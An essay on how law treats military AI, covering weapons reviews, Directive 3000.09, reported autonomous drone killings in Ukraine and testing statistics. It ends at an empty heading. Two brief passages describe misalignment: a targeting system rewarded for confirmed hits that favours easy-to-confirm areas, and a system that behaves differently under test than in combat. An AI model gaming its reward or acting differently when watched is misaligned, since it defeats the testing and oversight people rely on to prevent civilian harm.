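# Weapon, Tool or Subordinate: Analogies for AI Agency in Warfare

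## Background: agents, weapons and soldiers in the law of war

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to steer drones, pick out vehicles in video, rank possible targets or draft plans. The law of war developed around people and things, and this software fits neither category easily. Lawyers, officers and diplomats therefore describe it by comparison: as a munition, a piece of equipment, a subordinate soldier, a staff officer, or a hired agent with interests of its own. Each comparison is a framing, which applies the rules and expectations for one familiar kind of thing to military AI. The choice of framing settles much of the legal argument in advance, because lawyers check a munition before anyone fires it, whereas a soldier trains, takes orders and can stand trial.

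Most of the debate concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. No treaty deals with them specifically. States have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the November 2026 meeting ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The talks will continue until 2028. For now, the general rules on attacks govern the use of these weapons.

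### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, whichever side started it. Its most complete rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The core rules are also customary law, so they bind states that are not party to the treaty, including the United States.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 of the Protocol adds a ban on indiscriminate attacks. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review that defends the legality of many autonomous weapons, sets out what the ban covers: attacks not directed at a specific military objective,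 attacks using a weapon or method that cannot be so directed, and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Soldiers are also protected once they are out of the fight (*hors de combat*) because they are in enemy hands, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too badly hurt to defend themselves. Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" to be in that position, so the attacker's own belief is not decisive.

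Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, not on how the attack turned out. This standard goes back to the Hostages Case, one of the trials at Nuremberg after the Second World War.

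Article 57 sets out the precautions required before an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians, and refrain from launching an attack that would be disproportionate. Much of this work happens at a desk, hours or days beforehand. Software that helps plan an attack is therefore as much a matter for this body of law as software that flies the drone.

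A civilian death does not always violate these rules. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an autonomous anti-tank weapon that may mistake an excavator for a tank, used where civilians drive heavy construction vehicles. Whether using the weapon in a given area is lawful depends on how many civilians the commander should expect there, how important the enemy armour is, and whether another available weapon would achieve the same result with less risk to civilians.

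### Judging a weapon and judging a soldier

These rules apply differently to weapons and soldiers. Crootof (2018) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* that weapons are lawful or unlawful in themselves, while combatants act lawfully or unlawfully. Lawyers first look at a weapon's design. If nobody can aim it at a military objective, no state may use it anywhere. They also look at its use, because a weapon with a lawful design, such as a rifle, can still be used in an unlawful attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's parties to carry out this kind of legal check, known as a weapons review, on each new weapon, means or method of warfare.

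States train soldiers, give them orders and punish them for what they do, but do not review their design. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior who fails to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates can also be criminally liable. This system assumes that the people it governs can understand rules and fear punishment.

Crootof works the difference through for distinction. A soldier has to be able to tell a fighter from a farmer, and in her judgement the autonomous weapons of 2018 could not. A commander could nevertheless use such a weapon lawfully, by sending it only where civilians were unlikely to be. Classed as a weapon, then, the system was lawful to deploy; classed as a combatant, it was not, and nothing about the machine had changed between the two answers. (Crootof's own conclusion is that no existing analogy fits.)

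Her view of what machines can perceive is out of date. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* claims that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform and recognise a person who lays down arms and raises their hands. If so, some systems come closer to what lawyers expect of a soldier, at least against an army in uniform. Fighters in civilian clothes are much harder to identify. But the article's main argument, that distinction regulates the uses of weapons, does not depend on good perception. It would let a commander use even a system that recognises people poorly, where the expected risk to civilians is low enough. This treats the system as a weapon, since a soldier with equally poor eyesight would not get the same allowance.

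### Four senses of "agent"

The word "agent" turns up on every side of this debate, and it has at least four meanings.

In computing, an agent is software that pursues a goal by taking in information and using it to choose its next step. An AI agent, in current usage, does this over many steps and uses other software to act. Most now run on a language model. Crootof suggests in passing that "autonomous agent" might be a better name than "autonomous weapon system", because the usual term already encourages people to compare these systems with weapons.

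In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal. The purpose of this relation is to determine whose act it is when the agent acts. For example, a broker who signs a contract for a client binds the client.

Moral philosophers use the word "agent" for a being that can understand the reasons for and against an act, and can therefore justly be blamed. Adult humans are the standard example.

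Economists use "agent" to mean a delegate. Their principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting a delegate to act as the delegator wants when the delegate has different aims or its conduct is hard to observe. For example, a shop owner who pays a salesman by the sale may find that the salesman has been making promises the shop cannot keep. Economists share the word "principal" with lawyers, but they study whether the delegate will do the job rather than whether its signature is legally binding.

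An argument fails if the word "agent" changes meaning partway through. Suppose someone argues that targeting software is an agent, that agents answer for what they do, and that the software therefore answers for the deaths, not the officer who launched it. The first premise is true if an agent is anything that pursues goals, and the second is true if an agent is a being that others can blame. No single sense makes both true, so the conclusion does not follow. A chess program, for example, pursues a goal, but nobody holds it responsible for anything. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes made a related complaint in a 2016 briefing paper, which Crootof quotes. They wrote that many of the puzzles about accountability arise because people start by treating autonomous weapons as tools and end by treating them as moral or legal agents.

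Calling software the commander's "agent" also does not establish that the commander did the killing. The law can treat an agent's acts as the principal's, but legal agency ordinarily rests on an agreement between two persons, which software cannot enter. It applies mostly to contracts and civil claims, and does not by itself transfer criminal guilt. The commander may well be guilty, but a prosecutor would have to show it on other grounds.

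A less obvious version of the argument wrongly concludes that, because software is not a moral agent, it cannot have aims that differ from those of its users. The premise is widely accepted, and it is a fair warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of describing a machine as if it had human intentions, judgement or responsibility. But the economists' problem can arise whether or not the delegate has a conscience, as long as its behaviour tends towards something other than what the delegator wanted and the delegator cannot easily see it. For example, a planning system trained by rewarding it for confirmed hits could come to favour areas where hits are easy to confirm over areas where they matter. AI researchers call this misalignment, a system's pursuit of aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. Whether a given military system is misaligned is an empirical question,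 which cannot be settled by pointing out that the system is not a moral agent.

### What exists in late 2026

Crootof sorts weapons into four groups by autonomy. A rifle is inert, while a landmine is automated because it responds predictably to a preset trigger. Most fire-and-forget missiles are semi-autonomous because a person still has to take some step before the missile has a target or attacks it. Autonomous weapons select and engage targets on their own, and they existed before the debate about them began. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the usual definition includes the close-in defences that most navies have used against incoming missiles for decades. The war in Ukraine has added small drones with cheap computer vision.

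Its most common form is terminal guidance. A pilot chooses the target and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Until recently this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a report on the news site Censor.NET, describes a Ukrainian trial in which seven manufacturers each had to fly a drone two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Manufacturers needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six of the seven did. The ministry stresses that a human decides on the use of AI. The trial counted hits on a vehicle that everyone knew to be the target, so the result is little evidence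 of whether the software can tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

Target recognition goes further, because the software itself finds something to attack. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them (reported in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). This is hard to reconcile with the official Ukrainian position. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, the government and the defence ministry prohibit the use of AI in the final stage of an attack and leave the decision to fire to an operator. Brown's account mentions no operator who confirms each target, though it does not exclude one. Meduza,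 citing the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, adds that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

Decision-support systems analyse, rank or recommend, while a human formally decides. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their operation against Iran in early 2026, and Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping to make that pace possible. The figure does not show how many of those targets software proposed, or how long anyone looked at each.

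AI planning agents do more of the reasoning than decision-support systems do. A decision-support system might rank forty vehicles in a video feed. An agent told to cut a supply route could search intelligence reports and maps, run calculations in other programs, discard most of the options and give an officer a plan. The officer approves or rejects a plan that depends on many earlier choices by the agent, and may never see the options it discarded.

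### The killings reported from Ukraine

Two reports published in 2026 describe autonomous drones that killed people. The evidence behind them is of very different quality.

The earlier event became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published an account from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, who was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the source as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* dates the test to 2024. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which they searched a set area and attacked whatever they found.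 RBC-Ukraine reports that there was no video link and no recording of the attack. Piloted drones surveyed the area afterwards.

According to Kokhanovskyy, they found a couple of soldiers and one truck. Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that nobody has published footage or other direct proof. Later accounts nonetheless give a more definite death toll. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two dead, with the caution "if true", and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports at least two. The test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, so something else could have killed the soldiers and wrecked the truck. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the claim, because he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and would like Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy. His account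 may be accurate, but he is the only source for it, and nobody watched the attack.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, aged 41, and Roman Karpii, aged 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that Ukrainian investigators believed the drone had been flying without an operator. Meduza lists their reasons. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the fatal drone's group of about six sent out no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage. The data they recovered was unencrypted and included images of the terrain for navigation, and code that, the investigators say, showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

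In their reconstruction, operators set the petrol station as the destination, and the software was to pick the exact target, probably propane tanks, on arrival. The drone failed to clear a building on the way and blew up beside it, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but a drone that flies blindly to a fixed point needs no antenna either. The claim that software was choosing targets rests mainly on the code, and the people who read it belong to one side of the war. Nvidia independently identified some of the hardware from reporters' photographs of the modules in two other drones, but the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article. Russia was probably testing drones that choose their final target, and this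 was probably one of them. Still, it would be wrong to say that a machine chose to kill these three people. The operators had selected "a target category, not a victim", as Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts it, and the drone failed to hit a target in that category.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. It combines a planning agent with drones that recognise targets.

A captain commands a unit with ten loitering drones. Each drone can circle over an area until its software recognises a vehicle of a set type, and then attack without further human action. The unit's task is to stop enemy supply trucks. The captain passes the task to an AI agent, which reads intelligence reports and recent drone footage, compares several areas and proposes one as the search area. The captain approves the proposal, and the unit launches the drones.

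One drone's software classifies a civilian vehicle in the search area as an enemy supply truck. The drone strikes the vehicle and kills the three people in it. Nobody intended this, neither the captain, nor the crew that launched the drones, nor the developers of the agent or the recognition software. People disagree about who, if anyone, is liable.

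## The view that military AI is a weapon

Lawyers who class the captain's drones as weapons treat the three deaths much as they would treat deaths from a stray shell. They ask whether the weapon was lawful, whether it was lawful to use it in that area, and who made each decision. They do not ask whether the drone broke the law, because on this view a drone has no legal duties.

### Persons have duties, objects do not

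The international lawyer Marco Sassòli gave the argument its best-known form in 2014. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, quotes his claim that the difference between a weapon system and a human being is "not quantitative but qualitative". People are subjects of the law and weapons are objects, with no degrees in between. A drone that recognises a surrender 99 times in 100 is a better weapon than one that never does, but it is no closer to being a combatant. The US military's *Law of War Manual* likewise states that the rules on attacks bind persons, since an inanimate object could not take on an obligation.

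Sassòli's distinction explains why a commander may lawfully use a weapon that recognises people poorly. The duty to tell civilians from fighters falls on people, and it demands less of those who can see less. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares an infantryman clearing a trench with a pilot overhead. The infantryman can see and hear that an enemy is too badly hurt to fight, and must hold fire. The pilot usually cannot tell, and the law does not expect him to. Armies may lawfully fire artillery shells at military objectives even though a shell perceives nothing.

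However, legal status is partly a matter of choice. Companies are not human either, and American courts can convict them of crimes that their agents commit. Spadaro accepts that states may one day give autonomous weapons legal personality, but doubts that this would achieve much. Punishing a company also affects its managers and others with a stake in it, while reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any purpose of punishment. Sassòli's argument is strong as an account of present law, but it does not show that states could never change that law.

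Tim McFarland, who published a book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict in 2020, bases his argument on how the machines work. According to Spadaro, McFarland found no physical property or function, existing or expected, that makes an autonomous weapon legally different from any other weapon. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio signals, already do something similar to target selection, the most obvious candidate for such a difference. The crew decides what kind of emitter to attack and where, and the missile finds one. The captain's drones work the same way, but with a camera and a more complicated rule for recognising the target.

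McFarland also answers the objection that nobody controls such a weapon after launch. He defines control as shaping a machine's behaviour to achieve a human goal, and much of that happens before launch. It includes aiming and pulling a trigger, as well as the wider measures armed forces use to keep their use of force lawful, such as rules of engagement. Limits on the search area and flight time would also count, so a captain who cannot recall a drone may already have exercised a good deal of control over it.

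This answer works only if the earlier measures shape what the machine does. McFarland describes autonomy as the ability of a system to behave as desired, or to achieve goals that its operator gave it, without continuous instructions. Engineers have to establish whether a particular system behaves as desired, which is harder for trained software than for a seeker whose rules an engineer wrote out. Swarms add a further difficulty because, as Spadaro notes, an operator cannot steer a swarm as a whole, only change how its members respond to each other and to their surroundings.

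Soldiers do not always think of these machines as objects. Spadaro cites a study at the Dutch defence ministry that found military and civilian staff attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. McFarland considers attributing agency to a weapon a technical and legal mistake, and a UN expert group has also warned against anthropomorphism. The tendency is still a practical problem for the weapon view, because a crew that credits a drone with judgement may take less care over where to send it.

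### How a weapons review works

If an AI system is a weapon, the state must review it before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state that buys a foreign drone must therefore do its own review rather than rely only on the seller's. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

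Reviewers begin by defining what they are reviewing, which is easy for a rifle. For the captain's drone, the definition includes the airframe, the warhead, the camera, the exact version of the recognition software, the list of vehicle types the drone may attack and the instructions for its crew. A review that left out the software would be pointless, because the software determines what the warhead hits.

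They then decide which uses to consider. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol explains that a state must examine the normal or expected use of a weapon but need not foresee every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost anything. If the army plans to send the drone against supply trucks in open country near the front, the review covers that use, but approval for it is weak support for using the drone in a city.

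Some treaties ban particular weapons outright, such as chemical weapons and blinding lasers. States also may not use any weapon that causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective. The Protocol also forbids weapons that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. A small drone with an ordinary explosive charge should pass most of these checks easily. It is harder to determine whether a crew can direct the drone at military objectives when its software makes the final choice of target.

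That depends on evidence about performance. Reviewers need test results as well as a description of the design, because nobody can tell by inspecting a trained image classifier how it will classify a muddy civilian lorry at dusk. The tests must include civilian vehicles that resemble the target, at realistic distances and in bad light and weather. Reviewers also need to know how the drone behaves when its camera fails or an enemy jams its navigation.

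Reviewers can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it on conditions. They might allow the drone only by day, in areas civilians have left, and for no more than thirty minutes per search. Approval does not make any particular attack lawful. The captain must still verify targets and weigh the expected harm as far as is feasible, and he can do that properly only if he receives the conditions and the test results.

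A modified weapon needs a fresh review if the change affects its function or effects, as a new recognition model or a longer list of target types does. Article 36 mentions only "new" weapons, however, and leaves each state to decide when a modification is large enough to count. No international body checks the result, and the article does not oblige states to publish their reviews, so the rigor of a review depends on the state conducting it.

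People also disagree about how much software the review should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the AI agent that chose the captain's search area might need a review, as the drones do. Article 36 may already cover some of this software, because it applies to means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. But reviewers cannot list the plans that an agent may propose in the way they can list the vehicle types that a drone may attack.

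### Directive 3000.09

In addition to the legal review, the United States has a second set of checks for autonomy in weapons, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. The directive is meant to make failures, and the unintended attacks they could cause, less likely and less damaging. The Federation of American Scientists lists some of the causes of failure named in the 2012 version, including human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. This list fits the view of the machine as a weapon, which may break or which an enemy may interfere with.

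The directive defines an autonomous weapon system in the usual way. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target, so a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous and the captain's drones are autonomous. The captain's drones would stay autonomous even if a crew member watched them and could call off an attack, because the directive treats "operator-supervised" weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon.

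Its central rule is that the design of both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. Commanders and operators may exercise this judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to launch. A human need not approve every target, though people often assume the rule requires it. The rule does not ban autonomous weapons, but it excludes any that give their users no real basis for deciding whether to launch.

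Officials sometimes promise more human control than the directive requires. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report, also covers an unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Such systems could comply with the directive, but they would contradict the official's assurance if it is taken literally.

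Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The main exemptions are for non-lethal, non-kinetic systems, such as jammers, used against equipment, and for operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks and fire only at equipment, such as missiles, not at people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. Breaking Defense reports that the Deputy Secretary may waive either or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

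Outsiders cannot tell how strict the process is. When reporters asked which weapons had gone through it, a spokesperson declined to comment on any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A legislative provision recorded in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, would require the Secretary of Defense to tell congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration.

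The directive requires realistic tests of a weapon's hardware and software against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The results must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected and keep to the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot keep to these limits, it must break off the engagement or seek further input from the operator. The directive sets no numerical failure rate.

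President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense to question the "compressed" schedule and its risks to American and allied forces, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. Officials were still working on the text later in September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which draws on The Washington Post. The rules of January 2023 are still in force in December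 2026, unless the Pentagon has since issued a new version without publicity.

### What 300 trials without a failure show

Even if the army tests the captain's drone 300 times and it never attacks the wrong vehicle, it could still make a fair number of mistakes in use.

If a drone's chance of failing any one trial is *p*, its chance of completing 300 trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a drone that fails once in a hundred times, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, so after 300 trials without a failure, statisticians put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any long run without failures, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

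The 95% means that a drone with a failure rate of 1% or more would rarely pass the test. It does not mean that this drone has a 95% chance of having a lower failure rate. The difference matters if a manufacturer can keep submitting new versions. If it submits twenty, each with a failure rate of 1%, on average one will pass by luck.

At a failure rate just under 1%, 1,000 engagements would produce about ten failures on average, though chance could make it as few as four or as many as seventeen. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out a rate this high. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the army would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. In the Ukrainian test of terminal guidance, each manufacturer had only three attempts, and even three hits would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

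One of the calculation's two assumptions is that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. If the army flies 300 missions at the same truck in the same field on one afternoon, it learns little more than it would from a few missions. Failures in the field may also share a cause. If fresh snow makes civilian vans look like army trucks, the ten failures could all come in one morning.

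The other assumption is that the trials resemble the engagements in which the army will use the drone. Trials on a range with no civilian vehicles provide no evidence about whether the drone would mistake them for trucks. The assumption is especially hard to meet in war because enemies study the weapon and change their behaviour to defeat it. It would also fail if a misaligned system behaved differently in tests than in combat.

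No rule of international humanitarian law fixes an acceptable failure rate. Commanders use the rate to forecast an attack's effects. Ten mistakes in 1,000 engagements may be tolerable in an empty border zone, where the most likely mistake is hitting a wreck, but intolerable on a road that refugees use. Commanders have to judge the known error of an artillery piece in the same way, so people who hold the weapon view think AI failure rates raise no new issue in principle.

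### Who answers for a weapon

Because the drone cannot be held responsible, responsibility falls on the people who use it and on the state. The user is responsible for choosing to use the weapon, so in the invented case the captain is responsible for launching these drones in this area, given what he knew or should have found out about their error rate and civilian traffic. If the review limited the drones to areas without civilians and he sent them over a busy road, the software's mistake would not excuse him.

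Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The victims' side must show that the state broke a rule, but it does not need to find a guilty individual, which helps when many people contributed to a system. If the captain took every feasible precaution and the expected harm was not excessive, the three deaths may be a lawful accident.

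James Kraska, a law professor at the US Naval War College, argues in a 2021 article that commanders are directly accountable for the AI weapons they use. This accountability does not depend on treating the weapon as a subordinate that committed a crime. Spadaro describes Kraska's idea of accountability as broader than criminal responsibility, because it reflects how armed forces work and includes administrative and non-judicial measures. For example, a navy can relieve a captain whose ship has run aground without convicting him of a crime, and an army could do the same to an officer who used drones carelessly.

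Kraska's account fits the weapon view well. Commanders already answer in this way for their other equipment and the state of their units, and the threat to their careers gives them a reason to demand good test data before they accept a new weapon. But a reprimand is a modest response to three deaths. It also does not close the responsibility gap, since it would be unfair to discipline a commander for an error nobody could have foreseen.

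### Weapons that go on learning

The argument so far holds only if the weapon in use is the one that reviewers approved. Software that keeps learning in the field may no longer match the approved version. By June it may treat a vehicle differently from the version that passed in January, in which case the 300 trials in January did not test the software now in use. A shell does not change in this way, so this is an objection to the comparison itself.

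The usual reply is that armed forces can freeze the software, so that every drone in the field runs the approved version and does not learn during use. Crews send their recordings back to the developers, who train a new version, test it and submit it for another review before anyone installs it. The software still improves in steps, and reviewers can always identify the version they approved. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires further testing after changes to a system, and a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially.

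Freezing takes time, and armies at war have little of it. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a recent Pentagon memorandum meant to speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons. Under the memorandum, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That second rule is sensible for a new bracket or a larger battery, but with trained software it is hard to tell which changes are material. Developers who retrain the drone on new pictures of trucks may unintentionally alter how it classifies ambulances, and they would have to repeat the full set of tests to find out.

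Even a weapon whose software is frozen can become less reliable as its surroundings change. If the enemy starts to carry supplies in civilian vans, the old error rate no longer applies. Someone has to watch for this after the weapon is fielded, and American practice is uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers may improve.

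The reply works better for the drones than for the planning agent. Developers can completely freeze an image classifier or the language model inside an agent, but the agent's behaviour also depends on the intelligence reports it reads, the notes it keeps from earlier tasks and the other programs it uses. The army could erase the notes and fix the list of programs, but it could not freeze the reports, because the agent's job is to read new ones.

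## The view that military AI is equipment

Most military AI is used outside weapons, for tasks such as sorting intelligence reports, forecasting which trucks will need new gearboxes, writing software and routing messages around a jammed link. A supply clerk and a targeting officer may use the same language model. People who class AI as equipment group it with radar, maps and operating systems, which armies use in nearly everything they do, including attacks, but do not treat as weapons.

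### Judging each use

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, calls AI "a general-purpose enabling technology, like electricity, computers, or the internal combustion engine". *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) quotes him and concludes that it makes sense to ask whether a particular system is acceptable for a particular job in war, but not whether AI as a whole is acceptable. Similarly, electricity powers both field hospitals and missile launchers, and lawyers do not ask whether electricity itself complies with the law of war.

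On this view, the rules govern what people do with the software. If an officer uses a map to aim at a school, the officer breaks the rules on attacks, not whoever printed the map. Which rules apply also depends on the use. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), point out that military AI can fall under human rights law, environmental law, the law of the sea and space law as well as the law of war. They add that armed forces have used software for decades without much concern about its legality, and that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it does something useful.

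If military AI is equipment, the buyer also decides how to use it within the law. The law of war binds states but does not directly bind companies, as the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska notes in a University of Amsterdam (2026) interview. If the state answers for an attack, it seems reasonable that the state, rather than its supplier, should choose among the lawful ways to use what it bought. The Pentagon took this position in its dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models. This is a strong argument that the state has the authority to choose, but a weaker one that it has the knowledge to choose well, which requires knowing how the software behaves. Klonowska adds that a company's design choices affect whether users can comply with the law.

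### Is a target list a "means of warfare"?

All sides agree that the words "weapon, means or method of warfare" in Article 36 do not cover payroll software, but they disagree about decision-support systems that nominate targets. These systems help determine what an army attacks, although they do not fire anything themselves.

Klonowska (2022) argues that states should review AI decision-support systems under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which covers new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The Protocol defines none of these three terms. In her account, its drafters left them open so that states could not escape review by inventing a new kind of tool. She draws on Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces. In 2003 he defined means of warfare as equipment, such as mine-clearance vehicles, that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive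 capability of the force". On this definition, calling a program equipment does not exempt it from review.

Klonowska proposes four tests for such items. Reviewers would ask whether using the item could lead the state to break international law, whether it is integral to critical decisions such as targeting, whether it interprets or filters information instead of just displaying it, and whether the state intends it for the conduct of hostilities. A plain video feed from a drone needs no review, because it only displays information. Software that matches faces in the feed against a database of suspected terrorists needs review if soldiers use the matches to choose targets. The captain's planning agent, which filtered intelligence reports before it proposed a search area, would also need review. Her book chapter *Article 36* (2022) requires an item to meet all four tests, but its fourth test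 is whether the item contributes to critical offensive capabilities, which might exclude purely defensive software.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reaches the same conclusion about three systems that Israel reportedly used in its war with Hamas. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel marks buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Although human officers make the final decisions, Buchan classifies all three as means of warfare because they help those officers find the enemy. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE also argues for a review of Gospel and another Israeli system, Fire Factory.

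Opponents can point out that, as Klonowska acknowledges, lawyers used to read the treaty's "means and methods" together, as a weapon's design and its expected use. That reading leaves little room for software that is not part of a weapon. Opponents can add that a target list harms nobody until an officer acts on it, and that the rules on attacks already bind the officer. The wider reading also lacks a clear boundary. Buchan excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate, but an accurate map arguably improves an artillery unit's offensive capability as directly as a list of buildings does.

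The point about the officer proves little. The same rules bind an officer who fires a missile, yet states must still review the missile, because a check before purchase can catch defects that nobody would spot during an attack. Software that regularly mistook clinics for command posts would have such a defect. The boundary problem is more serious. Klonowska's third test settles the case of an ordinary map, which shows terrain but doesn't suggest targets. The test helps less with a program that ranks roads by traffic, because both supply officers and targeting officers could use the ranking.

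In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) found it unclear how far Article 36 covers decision-support systems, and noted that states and experts had not yet addressed the question systematically. They also report that the International Committee of the Red Cross regards software built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare and software that influences how forces use weapons as a method, and therefore thinks states should review both.

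Buchan (2026) cites mostly older national positions. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland said that they would consider a targeting sensor as part of the missile system it belongs to. According to Klonowska, they described what else counts as a means, apart from weapons, as "up for debate". The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Sowemimo (2026) notes that the definition of autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09 also leaves out decision-support software, so an American program that only nominates targets can fall outside both the review and the directive. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but a 2019 count that Buchan cites found fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons at all.

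Scholars have proposed ways to avoid the argument over terminology. Goussac and Liivoja favour a functional approach, in which the state asks whether international law regulates each function of a system and checks that the system allows compliance. People who hold the equipment view could accept this, since they also attach rules to uses. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), argue that states should review civilian software when they acquire it for use in conflict. This would include a commercial language model that an army bought for targeting.

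### What procurement does instead

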